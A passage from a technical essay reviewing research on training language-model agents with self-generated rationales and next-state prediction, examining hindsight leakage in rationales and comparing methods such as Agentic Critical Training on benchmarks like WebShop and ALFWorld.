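Self-reflection had its strongest results on TravelPlanner, where a plan succeeds only if it meets both the traveller's explicit requirements, such as the budget, and common-sense ones, such as not eating at the same restaurant every day. The gains came mainly from the common-sense requirements. With self-reflection, the share of the 8B model's plans that met all of these rose from 25.0% to 42.2%, while the share that met every explicit requirement rose only from 46.7% to 51.1%. The other two models also improved more on the common-sense requirements.

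This doesn't quite fit the shirt example, where the lesson is to respect a stated limit. The way Zhang and colleagues produced the TravelPlanner rationales may explain the difference. They had Llama-3.1-8B write reasoning that considered budget limits, minimum hotel stays, restaurant variety and completing the round trip. If the prompt listed those considerations, it gave the model rules that the demonstrations follow but never state, most of them common-sense requirements. The agents could then have learned the rules from the developers through the rationales. That would be a good use of rationales, but it wouldn't show that the agents learned anything from trying the alternatives.

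Larger models also benefited. On WebArena-Lite, self-reflection raised Llama-3.3-70B from 13.3% to 15.2% and Qwen-2.5-72B from 12.7% to 15.8%. Next-state prediction did better with both, at 16.4% and 17.6%.

### Unfamiliar tasks

If agents learn reasons as well as actions, they should benefit most on tasks where the demonstrations help least. Zhang and colleagues tested the same trained agents on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, question sets not used in SearchQA training, and harder variants of BFCL.

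The ALFWorld results broadly agree with this. With Llama-3.1-8B, imitation fell from 80.5% on familiar tasks to 63.3% on unfamiliar ones, while self-reflection fell from 85.2% to 72.7%, so its lead doubled from 4.7 points to 9.4. But for the 3B model, the lead shrank from 7.8 points to 3.1. Next-state prediction scored 78.1% on the unfamiliar tasks with the 8B model, so in this case learning what actions do carried over better than learning why one was preferable. On SearchQA's new question sets, self-reflection gained 3.3 to 4.2 points, more than on the familiar set.

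The average gains on BFCL range from 0.7 to 8.5 points, but two models got worse on a variant that removes the tool the agent needs, where the agent has to notice that no available tool will do the job. Self-reflection raised the 3B model from zero to 5.3% on this variant, while Qwen fell from 5.3% to 2.7% and the 8B model from 1.3% to zero. These declines amount to one or two tasks, so they may mean nothing. If they are real, a plausible reason is that every rationale in the training data argues for an action that was available and correct, and none concludes that the agent should stop and say that it lacks the right tool.

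### Reinforcement learning afterwards

When an environment does provide a score, developers can use early experience to prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did this in three environments with GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

For every model, agents that began with self-reflection ended with higher scores than those that began with imitation. On ALFWorld they reached 97.7% to 99.2%, compared with 91.4% to 93.8%. On WebShop all three models reached 89.8%, compared with 80.5% to 84.4%. On SearchQA they averaged 46.3 to 51.4 across four question sets, compared with 44.8 to 48.6. Next-state prediction again came close to self-reflection overall and scored slightly higher on WebShop.

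The result of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. Without an imitation stage first, it got Llama-3.1-8B to only 0.8% on WebShop, because there were almost no successes to reinforce at the start. More surprisingly, a gap of several points between imitation and early experience remained after training on the actual objective. Zhang and colleagues gave every run the same number of training steps, so the imitation-trained agents might have caught up with longer training. Early experience may also have left the agents more likely to try a wider range of actions, which would give reinforcement learning more varied attempts to learn from.

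### Fewer demonstrations, more alternatives

An agent needs fewer demonstrations when it also tries alternatives to the expert's actions. With half the ALFWorld demonstrations, both forms of early experience beat imitation on the full set. On WebShop, Zhang and colleagues report that an eighth was enough. Their chart appears to show 46.9% for self-reflection with an eighth of the data and 45.3% for imitation with all of it. But their main results give 47.3% for imitation, so a safer conclusion is that about 200 demonstrations with rationales worked roughly as well as 1,571 without. That is still a large reduction in data, provided the environment lets the agent go back and try other actions.

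Adding alternatives helped self-reflection only up to a point. On WebShop it scored 50.8% with one alternative per state, 57.0% with two, 59.4% with four and 49.6% with eight, as far as the chart can be read. On ALFWorld it peaked at 84.4% with two and dropped to 79.7% with eight, slightly below imitation. Next-state prediction kept improving up to eight alternatives on both benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. A small model struggles to compare many actions and results in one prompt, and a longer list is more likely to include an action that would also have succeeded. In one of their ALFWorld states, the task is to put two books on a bed, and the expert takes book 3 from a desk that holds three books. Taking book 1 would be just as good, but if it appears among the alternatives, the prompt still requires the model to explain why it may be worse. The model can either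 say that there is no difference, which gives the agent nothing to learn from, or invent a difference. Next-state prediction avoids this problem because "you pick up book 1" is the correct result of taking book 1, whichever book the expert chose.

The best number of alternatives probably depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues recommend two to four, but they compared different numbers only on WebShop and ALFWorld, with one model. For TravelPlanner, which has the largest gains, they used up to 30. Most of the alternatives there are competing flights, hotels and restaurants with visible prices, and a list of prices is easier to compare than eight web pages.

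### Ungrounded rationales and preference pairs

To find out what produced the gains, Zhang and colleagues compared early experience with simpler methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Prompting with longer reasoning | 1.6 | 28.4 |
| Imitation | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Imitation with longer reasoning when tested | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| STaR-style rationales | 25.0 | 74.2 |
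| Preference training (DPO) | 53.1 | 82.8 |
| Next-state prediction | 58.6 | 85.9 |
| Self-reflection | 58.2 | 85.2 |

Making an agent reason at greater length didn't reproduce the gains. It helped the untrained model slightly but made the imitation-trained one much worse, because that model had learned to answer with only an action and strayed from the task when made to write more.

For the STaR-style control, the model wrote a rationale at each expert state without seeing any alternatives or results. Zhang and colleagues then applied STaR's filter, keeping only the rationales that led the model to the expert action. Agents trained on these rationales scored lower than agents trained without rationales, by 22.3 points on WebShop and 6.3 on ALFWorld. The rationales often mentioned tools or facts that did not exist, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that grounding makes the difference.

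The comparison shows that adding rationales doesn't in itself improve the agent, and that bad ones can do a lot of damage. It is weaker evidence about grounding, because the two sets of rationales differ in several other ways. The model seldom predicted the expert action, so few STaR-style examples passed the filter. With the number of training steps held equal, the agent must have gone over that small set many times. The examples that passed also came from states where the model already chose correctly, whereas self-reflection covers states where it would have chosen differently. Self-reflection also names the alternatives, which could help even if the model never learned what they led to.

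It is also unclear whether the prompts for WebShop and ALFWorld contained the outcomes. If they didn't, observed outcomes can't explain the 33-point gap between self-reflection and STaR-style rationales on WebShop, and the amount of data and the named alternatives are likelier causes.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, gives a different comparison. It uses the expert action a and an alternative a′ without any explanation. With π₀ for the model before this training, σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β for a constant, the loss for one pair is

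L = − log σ( β [ log (π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) − log (π(a′ | s) / π₀(a′ | s)) ] )

The loss falls as the expert action becomes more likely relative to the alternative. Because it depends only on this difference, it can fall even while both actions become less likely, as long as the alternative drops faster. The lost probability then goes to actions outside the pair. This may be why training collapsed within tens of steps on both benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues don't investigate the cause. The scores in the table come from the best version before the collapse.

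DPO training only marks which action was better, and it soon collapsed. It still beat imitation by 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld, about half of self-reflection's gain. A more stable form of preference training might close more of the gap with self-reflection, so this control doesn't show that the agent needs written reasons.

The WebShop filter takes the states with rationales only from the shorter demonstrations, which also remain in the ordinary expert data, so the agent gets extra practice on the better shoppers' choices. An imitation baseline that repeated the same 6,235 steps without rationales would show how much of the 10.9-point gain comes from that extra practice. The amount of training is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that self-reflection used the same number of training steps as imitation and in another that it used the same number of passes through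 the data, which would mean more steps because its dataset is larger.

### A test with the wrong outcomes

Zhang and colleagues didn't run a shuffled control, such as giving the model outcomes from the wrong actions or training an agent on rationales from the wrong states. Either test would keep the amount and style of the text the same, but the text would no longer match the action or state it was paired with.

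In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on next-state prediction, using reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B read a state and an action, reasoned about what would happen, and wrote a prediction. Its reward depended on how close the prediction was in meaning to a target. In the normal condition, the target was the true next state. In the mismatched condition, it was a real observation from some other step, so opening a microwave might be paired with a view of a desk. In another condition, a coin flip determined each reward, regardless of the prediction. The table gives their ALFWorld results, in percentages, when the prompt included a list of permitted commands.

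| Training | Success on one attempt | Correct predictions | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 45.75 | 24.69 |
| True next states | 37.30 | 57.00 | 3.26 |
| Mismatched next states | 34.55 | 27.25 | 2.13 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 30.41 | 52.75 | 1.92 |

Mismatched targets made the model much worse at predicting what its actions would do, but it kept 89% of the gain in task success. With coin flips as targets, it kept 73%. Without the list of commands, the agent trained on mismatched targets scored 14.52%, higher than the 8.95% scored by the agent trained on true outcomes. A second training method, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that could see the next state, gave similar results with the list, scoring 29.29% with true states and 26.69% with mismatched ones.

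Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents were less likely to get stuck in loops and more likely to consider several actions before choosing one. Most of the improvement seems to come from practice at reasoning about actions in this environment, whatever the content of that reasoning.

This doesn't overturn the early experience results. Che and colleagues started from a model that failed to carry out an action on 63% of its steps, and much of its improvement probably came from learning to give valid commands and stop repeating itself. Imitation already teaches those skills, so early experience has to teach something more to improve on it. Training on true outcomes also helped somewhat when the agent had the command list and only one attempt. But the experiment shows how an agent can improve after training on outcomes without learning much from their content.

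Predicting everything may also be a poor use of training, because much of a web page is irrelevant to the next click. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has the agent state what it understands about a situation and what it is unsure of, and builds the training targets from those statements. This consistently beat ordinary next-state prediction across several sizes of Qwen model. Self-reflection is similarly selective, since a rationale mentions only the results that are relevant to the choice, which is a reason to expect the content of a rationale to matter more than the content of a full prediction.

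A shuffled version of self-reflection would test that expectation. The developers would keep the states, expert actions and alternatives, but swap the recorded outcomes before the model wrote its rationales, so the red shirt's page might now show a price of $12. If agents trained on these explanations still gained ten points on WebShop, the accuracy of the explanations could not have caused the gain.

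## What the published rationales say, and what observed outcomes can justify

A shuffled control would show whether a rationale's accuracy affects the trained agent. Checking how accurate the rationales are is easier. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues print one training example for each of their eight environments, with rationales written by Llama-3.1-8B. These eight hand-picked examples show what kinds of fault got into the training data, but not how often each occurs.

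All eight rationales name the expert action, and most end with a statement that it is the best choice. These elements alone don't make a rationale informative, so the last column of the table omits them and gives only the remaining reason.

| Environment | Expert action | Grounded? | Remaining reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Take a book from the desk | Yes, except for an untested plan to carry two | The task needs books, and examining furniture reveals nothing |
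| WebShop | Choose "non-ears blue" | Mostly | The request asks for blue |
| BFCL | Move a log file to "archive" | Yes, but with a fact from another command | Other commands delete or sort files |
| Tau-Bench | Look up a customer's ID | Yes, but with the result of the lookup | The tool takes the details the customer gave |
| SearchQA | Search for a specific office-holder | Yes | The query is more specific than the others |
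| ScienceWorld | Connect a battery to a wire | No, the circuit isn't complete | Almost none |
| TravelPlanner | Book the only flight | Partly | Without a flight there is no trip |
| WebArena-Lite | Open the Reports menu | Yes | The current page has no sales figures |

### Facts that came from acting

In the Tau-Bench example, a customer gives the name Sophia Nguyen and a zip code, and the expert calls a tool that finds the matching user ID. The model justifies the call partly by writing that it "has produced a valid user ID outcome", and quotes the ID, sophia_nguyen_2370. The claim is grounded, because the environment did return that ID, but it is also hindsight leakage, because nobody could have known the ID before making the call. An agent that learns to write such rationales must state an ID before looking it up, copying the name from the conversation and making up the number. The rationale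 then stays in the agent's history, where a later step might use the invented ID instead of the real one.

The alternatives in this example are also odd because they all call find_user_id_by_name_and_zip, a tool that doesn't exist. To get more variety, Zhang and colleagues had removed the expert's tool from the list before asking the model for alternatives, and the model apparently guessed a name for the missing tool. An agent that can see the right tool has little reason to make this mistake. A better rationale would need only information that was already available: the agent has to identify the customer before changing an order, the customer has given a name and zip code, and one of the listed tools takes exactly those two details.

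The BFCL request is to move a log file into "a new directory 'archive'". The model writes that creating the directory is "redundant since 'archive' already exists". In the printed example, only the recorded result of `ls`, the command that lists a directory, shows that it exists. The model also writes that "listing its contents won't help", apparently dismissing that same command. An agent that hasn't checked whether the directory exists would do well to run `ls` first, because on an ordinary Unix system, moving a file to a directory that doesn't exist just renames the file.

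Some of what a model learns from an outcome is general knowledge of the environment rather than leakage. In the ALFWorld example, the model writes that examining the desk or drawers "does not surface new items", after the simulator returned "Nothing happens". From thousands of such examples, an agent can learn that examining furniture it is already looking at is usually pointless, and it can apply this to a new task without trying the action first. But it has to look up a user ID or the contents of a directory each time. A fair test for leakage is whether someone who knew the environment well, but had seen only the current state, could have known the fact.

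The samples also help show whether the prompts included the outcomes. The Tau-Bench and BFCL rationales contain facts that came from outcomes. In the ScienceWorld rationale, the model writes that connecting a door to a freezer would result in the door being connected to the freezer, which reads like a copied result. The WebShop rationale contains nothing that the product page didn't already show, so it remains unclear whether the prompts included outcomes in that environment, where self-reflection had some of its largest gains.

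### Weak reasons for good actions

In the ScienceWorld example, the agent has to find out whether aluminium foil conducts electricity, and the expert connects one terminal of a battery to a yellow wire. The model writes about this action, "I'm not sure if this is relevant". Later it calls the same action the most logical choice "because it directly addresses my task". The model found no new evidence in between, but the prompt required it to endorse the expert's action.

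The rationale also includes the claim that the connection would "complete the circuit". But the only earlier connection it lists is a wire on the battery's other terminal, so there is no closed loop for the foil to be part of. A better rationale would be that current has to run from the battery through the foil and a light bulb and back again, that one terminal already has a wire, and that the other now needs one. This predicts the expert's action and also indicates what to do next.

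If this rationale is typical, the model's large gain on ScienceWorld came from something other than sound reasoning about circuits.

The TravelPlanner example is a three-day trip for one person with a budget of $1,700. The only flight available costs $474. The model's rationale describes it as "the most cost-effective option", which is true only because there are no others. The rationale also includes the claim that the flight "satisfies all constraints", though the plan doesn't yet include a hotel, meals or a way home. The useful part is the remark that skipping transport "prevents reaching the destination". A better rationale would state that the flight leaves $1,226 for two nights, meals and the return journey, so that the agent could use that figure in its next choice.

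In the WebShop example, the shopper wants blue wireless headphones for under $130. The agent is on the page of a $24.99 pair that comes in several colours, including "non-ears blue", which the expert clicks, and "blue with ears". The model's rationale is that the other actions don't address the colour or "may lead to irrelevant results", which could apply to almost any action on any page. Its reason for rejecting the eared version is that it "may not be the desired style", but the request doesn't mention ears. The rationale leaves out the "Buy Now" button, the most instructive alternative on the page. A better rationale would be that the price is fine but the agent hasn't chosen a colour yet, so it should choose a blue version before buying, and either one fits the request.

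The SearchQA and WebArena-Lite rationales are better. The SearchQA question asks for the ninth governor-general of the country that contains the village of Boridi. The agent has already identified the country as Papua New Guinea, and the expert now searches for its ninth governor-general. The search returned the name, Sir Michael Ogio, but the model leaves it out. It writes "I'm hoping to find a document" that gives the name, and says this query is more likely to work than two broader ones. Stating the unseen result as an expectation avoids the leakage, even though the researchers' description makes clear that the model had the search results.

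In one WebArena-Lite example, the task is to find a shop's three best-selling products in January 2023, and the expert opens the Reports menu on the shop's administration site. The model's rationale is that the current page lists stock but not sales, that reports typically include sales figures, and that going back to the dashboard "may only provide limited summary widgets" with no detailed filters. The rationale compares the options by what the task requires, which is sales for a particular month.

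### What a single next state can't show

Even this good rationale claims more than the observed outcomes support. Going back took the agent to a dashboard with a Bestsellers tab, while clicking Reports, as the expert did, opened a menu. From those two results alone, going back looks closer to the goal. The expert's click is better only if the reports can be narrowed to January 2023 and the Bestsellers tab can't, and neither result shows whether this is true.

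Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for how good an action is. If taking action a in state s leads to state s′, the action's value is

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards, and γ is a number slightly below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. If an action's result is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible next states. The expert action is better than an alternative if its Q is higher. Early experience records the next state for both actions, but not r or V.

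Suppose an agent with a $20 limit has opened the page of a $30 red shirt. "Back to Search" returns it to a list it has already seen, while "Buy Now" leads to a page confirming the purchase. Let the reward be 1 for buying a suitable shirt and 0 otherwise, and let the discount factor γ be 0.95. Suppose the list is worth 0.6 because the agent usually goes on to find a suitable shirt. Going back is then worth 0 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Buying is worth 0 because the shirt is too expensive and the session is over. Going back is therefore the better action, even though it undoes a step and buying leads to a page that looks like success.

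In the headphones example, the expert's click on a colour led to nearly the same product page, whereas "Buy Now" led to a thank-you page with a reward score. The score would have been direct evidence of how good the purchase was, but the stored summary of the page mentions it without giving the number. In the travel example, skipping the flight leaves the whole $1,700 unspent, so the budget line makes skipping look like the better choice.

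A capable model will often rank such actions correctly anyway, because it learned in earlier training that shoppers don't want the wrong shirt and travellers need to make their trip. The observed outcome can support a claim about what the next page contains, but the claim that one action is better is still a prediction.

Some outcomes are enough to show that another action would have been better. If an action changes nothing and earns no reward, the agent is still in state s but has used up a step. Even with the best possible play from then on, the action is worth γV(s), which is less than V(s) whenever the task can still succeed, so some other action must be better. "Nothing happens" is therefore good evidence against examining a drawer, and many error messages are good evidence against the actions that produced them. The argument doesn't extend to `ls`, which leaves the files unchanged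 but gives the agent new information.

V also depends on who acts next. An expert might choose a complicated search filter because it can use the filter well. If the agent would get stuck using the filter, a simpler search is better for it, and a rationale for the expert's choice would be bad advice.

To estimate V, developers could run the agent from each next state several times and count the successes. For the 7,044 expert steps on WebArena, with five alternatives each, ten runs per action would mean about 420,000 runs. Developers would also need a way to score the runs, which many environments don't provide.

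In medicine, researchers can't go back and try the other treatment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, its system recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The records contain outcomes only for treatments that doctors gave, so Pei and colleagues trained a separate numerical model, called a critic, to estimate the value of a treatment. The critic's target for each recorded treatment is r + γV(s′), where the reward r is 1 if the patient survives the hospital stay, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step. The critic has to extrapolate for treatments that doctors rarely gave in similar cases.

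On 500 patients not used in training, the system's choices had an estimated value of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the clinicians' choices. But the 0.88 estimate gave so much weight to a few patients that its effective sample size was 1.9. Even a method built to evaluate treatments that patients didn't receive provided little evidence about them, so a language model's opinion of an action it followed for one step also deserves caution.

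A successful demonstration is some evidence for the expert action because it shows that the action can lead to success, but it doesn't rule out success through the alternatives. The prompt and the WebArena filter both rely on the assumption that the expert is right. Zhang and colleagues describe the WebArena demonstrations as successful but possibly suboptimal, so some of the explanations the filter discarded may have been correct.

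### An expert who knows which drawer

Hindsight can also make an agent worse at choosing, even if every rationale in its training data is true. Suppose a key is in drawer A in 70% of tasks and in drawer B in 30%. The state doesn't show which, but the expert always opens the right drawer, perhaps because the demonstrations come from a program that can read the simulator's records. A model given the outcomes will write "the key is in drawer A" for 70% of the demonstrations and "the key is in drawer B" for the rest. These rationales are grounded and highly informative, since they predict the expert action perfectly.

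The trained agent has only the state to go on. If it writes the rationale for A with probability p, its average loss on this choice is

− 0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. An agent that reproduces the rationales by sampling therefore chooses A 70% of the time, wherever the key is. It is right when it chooses A and the key is in A, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or when it chooses B and the key is in B, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. That makes 58% in total. Always opening A would succeed 70% of the time, but training pushes the agent away from this policy. At p = 0.99, the loss is 1.39, compared with 0.61 at p = 0.7.

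Lowering the sampling temperature makes the agent favour its most likely choice. At 0.4, the setting Zhang and colleagues used on ALFWorld, this agent would choose A about 89% of the time and be right about 66% of the time. At zero, it would always choose A and be right 70% of the time. At any temperature, it would still always assert a location it hasn't seen.

Plain imitation has the same 58% problem, because the expert's actions are split in the same way. Training on rationales adds the false assertions. If an agent writes that the key is in A and then finds A empty, its history contains a false statement, and it was never trained on an example of saying that it doesn't know.

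The damage is greater if the agent could have found out which drawer was right. Suppose a note on the table identifies the right drawer. An agent that reads the note first will always succeed, though it takes one extra step. The expert never needs the note, so the demonstrations never include reading it, and a model defending the expert would dismiss reading it as a detour. The BFCL rationale has the same flaw, because it cites the directory's existence as a reason to skip the kind of step that would reveal it.

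An honest rationale for A would be that the key is usually there, and that the agent can try B if A is empty. No honest rationale from the same state would favour B. If developers dropped the cases where the state did not support the expert action, all the remaining rationales would favour A, and an agent trained on them alone would be right 70% of the time. Mixing the original demonstrations back in, as Zhang and colleagues do, would move the agent's choices back towards the 70–30 split.

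### Keeping later facts out

Some methods deliberately give a teacher model hindsight, but an agent that has to explain itself before acting needs rationales it could have written at the time. *EvoCUA* (2026) takes one precaution for agents that operate a computer, which is to withhold the outcome from the model that writes the rationales. At every step except the first and last, that model receives the instruction, the history, the current screen and the recorded action, but not the next screen. This would have kept the user ID out of the Tau-Bench rationale. It wouldn't solve the drawer problem, because the action itself reflects the expert's knowledge. Given "open drawer B", the model would have to invent a reason for B, much as STaR's model did when it had only the answer.

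NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model that writes its reasoning before planning a car's path, uses a stricter procedure. Its developers found that annotators for earlier driving datasets often saw the whole video, so their explanations mentioned events the driver couldn't yet have seen. Their rule is that "all evidence must originate from the observed history window".

To apply the rule, annotators first pick the moment of decision. If the car is reacting to something, this is usually half a second before it starts to change speed or direction. They watch the two seconds before that moment and list whatever might affect the decision, such as a pedestrian or a red light. After making the list, they watch the next six seconds to see what the car did. They discard unsafe or illegal driving, pick the decision from a fixed list and write an explanation using the causes they listed earlier, along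 with any relevant route instructions or traffic rules. If no listed cause accounts for the decision, they mark it as unobserved and briefly say why. The demonstrations with the key in drawer B would need the same mark.

A second annotator checks every example, and auditors check another 10 to 20%. But people label only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, a model such as GPT-5 follows similar steps. The model also receives the later video, and only an instruction in its prompt limits its search for causes to the first two seconds. That instruction may have little effect, as with the hidden answers in Peng's experiments.

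The developers tested the structured explanations on 2,000 examples, using GPT-5 as a judge whose verdicts agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The structured explanations scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. The comparison covers the whole format, including the fixed list of decisions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence rule.

The later video can also influence which causes the annotator selects. Suppose two pedestrians are visible, one on each side of the road, and the car later slows for the one on the left. An annotator who has seen this will cite the left pedestrian. This cause is probably correct, and the pedestrian was visible in time, but the first two seconds may not have shown which of the two the car would slow for.

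Careful training text also doesn't ensure that the car's planned path depends on the model's reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted conflicting rationales for the same scene, in favour of emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, into driving models including AlpaMayo-1.5, a later model in the same family. The planned path barely changed as long as the model had camera images or a record of its own motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) also found, in four driving models, that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), reasoning about counterfactuals made driving decisions more cautious without tying them more closely to what was in the images. Text that compares actions can therefore change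 behaviour without teaching the model which facts matter.

Pei and colleagues go further and remove the rationale from the decision. One language model proposes treatments, the critic picks one, and then a separately trained language model writes the rationale from the chosen treatment and up to four observations of the patient, none later than the decision. The rationale therefore can't affect the treatment, whereas in early experience it is meant to improve the choice. Pei and colleagues accept this, and they tell readers not to treat the rationale as an account of how the system chose.

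Their training rationales still began with hindsight, because a teacher model wrote the original explanations with access to each patient's full record and outcome. The researchers removed the outcomes, checked each statement about the patient against earlier observations, and rebuilt the text in a fixed format that gives each measurement with its time and value. They acknowledge that "residual hindsight bias" may remain. It could affect which observations the explanations emphasize. If the record showed that a patient's kidneys later failed, the teacher might have stressed an early kidney reading that nobody would have singled out at the time. Checking the facts would not catch this, because the reading would be real and correctly dated.

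### Checking a rationale claim by claim

Developers can also measure leakage after the text is written. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, do this for forecasts rather than agents. They ask language models to predict events that have already happened, using only information from before a cutoff date. A model then splits each rationale into single factual claims. For claims that need checking, a search finds the earliest date the fact was public, and the claim is a leak if that date falls after the cutoff.

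Some leaks matter more than others, so they also measure how much each claim moves the prediction. They rerun the forecast with different subsets of the claims and estimate each claim's Shapley value φ, which is the average change from adding that claim, over all the orders in which the claims could be added. With ℓ equal to 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for any other, the score is

leakage = Σᵢ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

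The same calculation works for a shopping agent. Suppose a rationale for the blue shirt claims that the shopper wears a medium, which the request states, and that the red shirt has no medium left, which appears only after a click. Suppose also that the first claim alone doesn't change the probability of choosing blue, the second alone raises it by 0.1, and both together raise it by 0.4. The first claim adds 0 or 0.3, depending on whether it is added first or second, for an average of 0.15. The second claim adds 0.1 or 0.4, for an average of 0.25. The leakage score is the second claim's share of the total increase, 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%.

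One of the forecasting questions was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a cutoff of September 1, 2018. The rationale had seven claims, and four described the settlement at the end of September. The model had dated three of those four to late August, so relying on its dates would have hidden the leak. The rationale's leakage score was 46%.

Telling a model to use only earlier information didn't reliably prevent leaks. With only that instruction, leakage was 11.7% in forecasts of Supreme Court decisions, 26.0% for share returns at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and 58.5% for basketball salaries. Having a model find the leaked claims and redo the forecast without them cut these figures to between 5% and 12%. Performance barely changed on the court cases (0.815 to 0.813) but fell from 0.704 to 0.602 on the shares. Later facts help most where the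 earlier evidence is weakest, as with the drawers. A forecaster can learn a good deal from earlier evidence about how a court will rule, but very little about a pandemic nobody has heard of yet.

Claims should be easier to date for agents than for news, because an agent's log records the step at which each fact first appeared. A program could flag the user ID in the Tau-Bench rationale by checking whether the ID appears in the log before the call. Measuring each claim's influence would take more computation, since ten claims have 1,024 possible subsets, but developers who only want clean training data could skip it and drop every rationale containing a fact that first appeared after the decision. This filter would still miss the kind of bias that worries Pei and colleagues, where every fact was available in time but the model writing the rationale selected those facts because it had access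 to the result.

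## Agentic Critical Training: rewarding the choice and leaving the rationale free

Liu and colleagues published Agentic Critical Training (ACT) in March 2026 and later revised it. ACT shows a model an expert action and an alternative without labelling them. The model reasons in its own words and picks one, and a program rewards it for picking the expert's. The model is given no rationale to copy, and the reward depends only on its choice. Because the model writes its rationale before it knows which action is right, it can't cite later facts or pick its evidence to suit the result.

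### From a pair of actions to a reward

At each state in a demonstration, the untrained model proposes one action. If the proposal matches the expert action, the developers drop it. Otherwise they put the two actions in random order, so that the model can't score well by always choosing the first. The prompt contains the task, the recent history, the current observation, the permitted actions (where the environment can list them) and the two candidates. The model must think about which candidate is better and then write its choice inside a pair of tags.

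ACT doesn't carry out either action in the environment. It therefore suits environments that can't return to an earlier state, and its rationales can't leak an outcome. But anything the model writes about what an action would lead to is a prediction, whereas early experience shows the model the resulting state before it writes the rationale.

The reward is 1 for choosing the expert action and 0.1 for any other permitted action. A response without the tags loses 0.5. WebShop has no 0.1 reward, because nobody can list every permitted search query.

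Training uses GRPO. For a response with reward r, in a group of responses to the same prompt with mean reward r̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose five of eight responses choose the expert action, two choose the alternative and one omits the tags. The mean reward is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the advantages are about 0.74 for the expert action, −0.87 for the alternative and −1.94 for the response without tags. If all eight choose correctly, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair, so it learns mostly from pairs where its responses differ.

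After this stage, the model goes through ordinary imitation learning on the expert actions and then, optionally, reinforcement learning. The finished agent writes its actions directly instead of choosing between two candidates.

### Which rationales the reward favours

ACT raises the probability of whatever the model wrote before a correct choice, rather than training it to copy a fixed rationale. Suppose the model writes about the budget in half its responses and the colour in the other half. It then picks the correct shirt, the $15 blue one, 90% of the time after writing about the budget and 40% of the time after writing about the colour. If both shirts are permitted choices, the average rewards are 0.91 and 0.46, so training shifts the model towards writing about the budget. In this sense ACT rewards informative rationales, as measured by how often the model chooses correctly after writing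 them.

If the model picks the blue shirt 80% of the time whichever subject it discusses, training doesn't favour either subject. The reward improves the text only where the choice depends on it. Even then, writing "the red shirt costs $45" gets the same reward as giving the true price of $30 if it leads to the same click. The penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point doesn't restrain the wording either, because it has zero weight in the settings Liu and colleagues list.

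ACT works better than imitation when the expert has information the model lacks. In the example where the key is in drawer A 70% of the time, always choosing A gets an average reward of 0.73 and always choosing B gets 0.37. ACT therefore pushes the model towards always opening A, rather than towards the 70–30 split that imitation teaches. The imitation stage that follows would undo some of this. ACT also gives the same reward whether the model writes "the key is in A" or "the key is usually in A".

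The program has no way to check whether the expert was right. Liu and colleagues assume that the untrained model's actions are worse on average, and they report that most of the sampled alternatives were identifiably worse. The assumption is reasonable as an average but can be false for a single pair. If the task needs any two books and the expert took book 3, choosing book 1 earns 0.1. Where the expert's pick was arbitrary, such rewards are noise and tend to cancel out. Where the expert had a habit, such as taking the last book listed, the model can learn the habit and be rewarded whatever reason it gives. If the expert made a mistake, bad reasoning that leads to the expert's action earns more than sound reasoning that leads to a better one.

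Some pairs may also be too easy. The filter removes only duplicates, so the model can reject an alternative that isn't on the list of permitted actions without any judgement about the task. On WebShop, where the demonstrations come from people, the model might learn to recognise how people word their searches.

### Two other ways of training on comparisons

Besides early experience, Liu and colleagues compare ACT with two methods that fine-tune on constructed text. The first is *SAND* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025). At each expert state, the agent samples five actions. If they all match the expert's, the step stays as it is. Otherwise, the agent follows each candidate to the end of the task and receives the final score. The original, untuned model then critiques each action based on its results and combines the critiques into one passage that compares the candidates and justifies the expert's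 action. The agent trains on these passages, and the process runs three times. Following each action to the end gives the model some evidence of the action's value, which the next page alone often doesn't provide, although one attempt per action gives a noisy estimate.

The second method teaches recovery from mistakes. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to collect successful and failed attempts that begin the same way. The agent then finds its own first error in a failed attempt. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) says it does this by labelling each action good, bad or uncertain. The training text follows the failed attempt up to the error, adds a short reflection and continues with the successful attempt. Because the successful ending was recorded without the error, it might not fit the situation the error created. For example, if the agent had picked up the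 wrong object, the text might continue as though its hands were empty.

### Results on two models

The tables give success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop and average scores out of 100 for ScienceWorld. The first is for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
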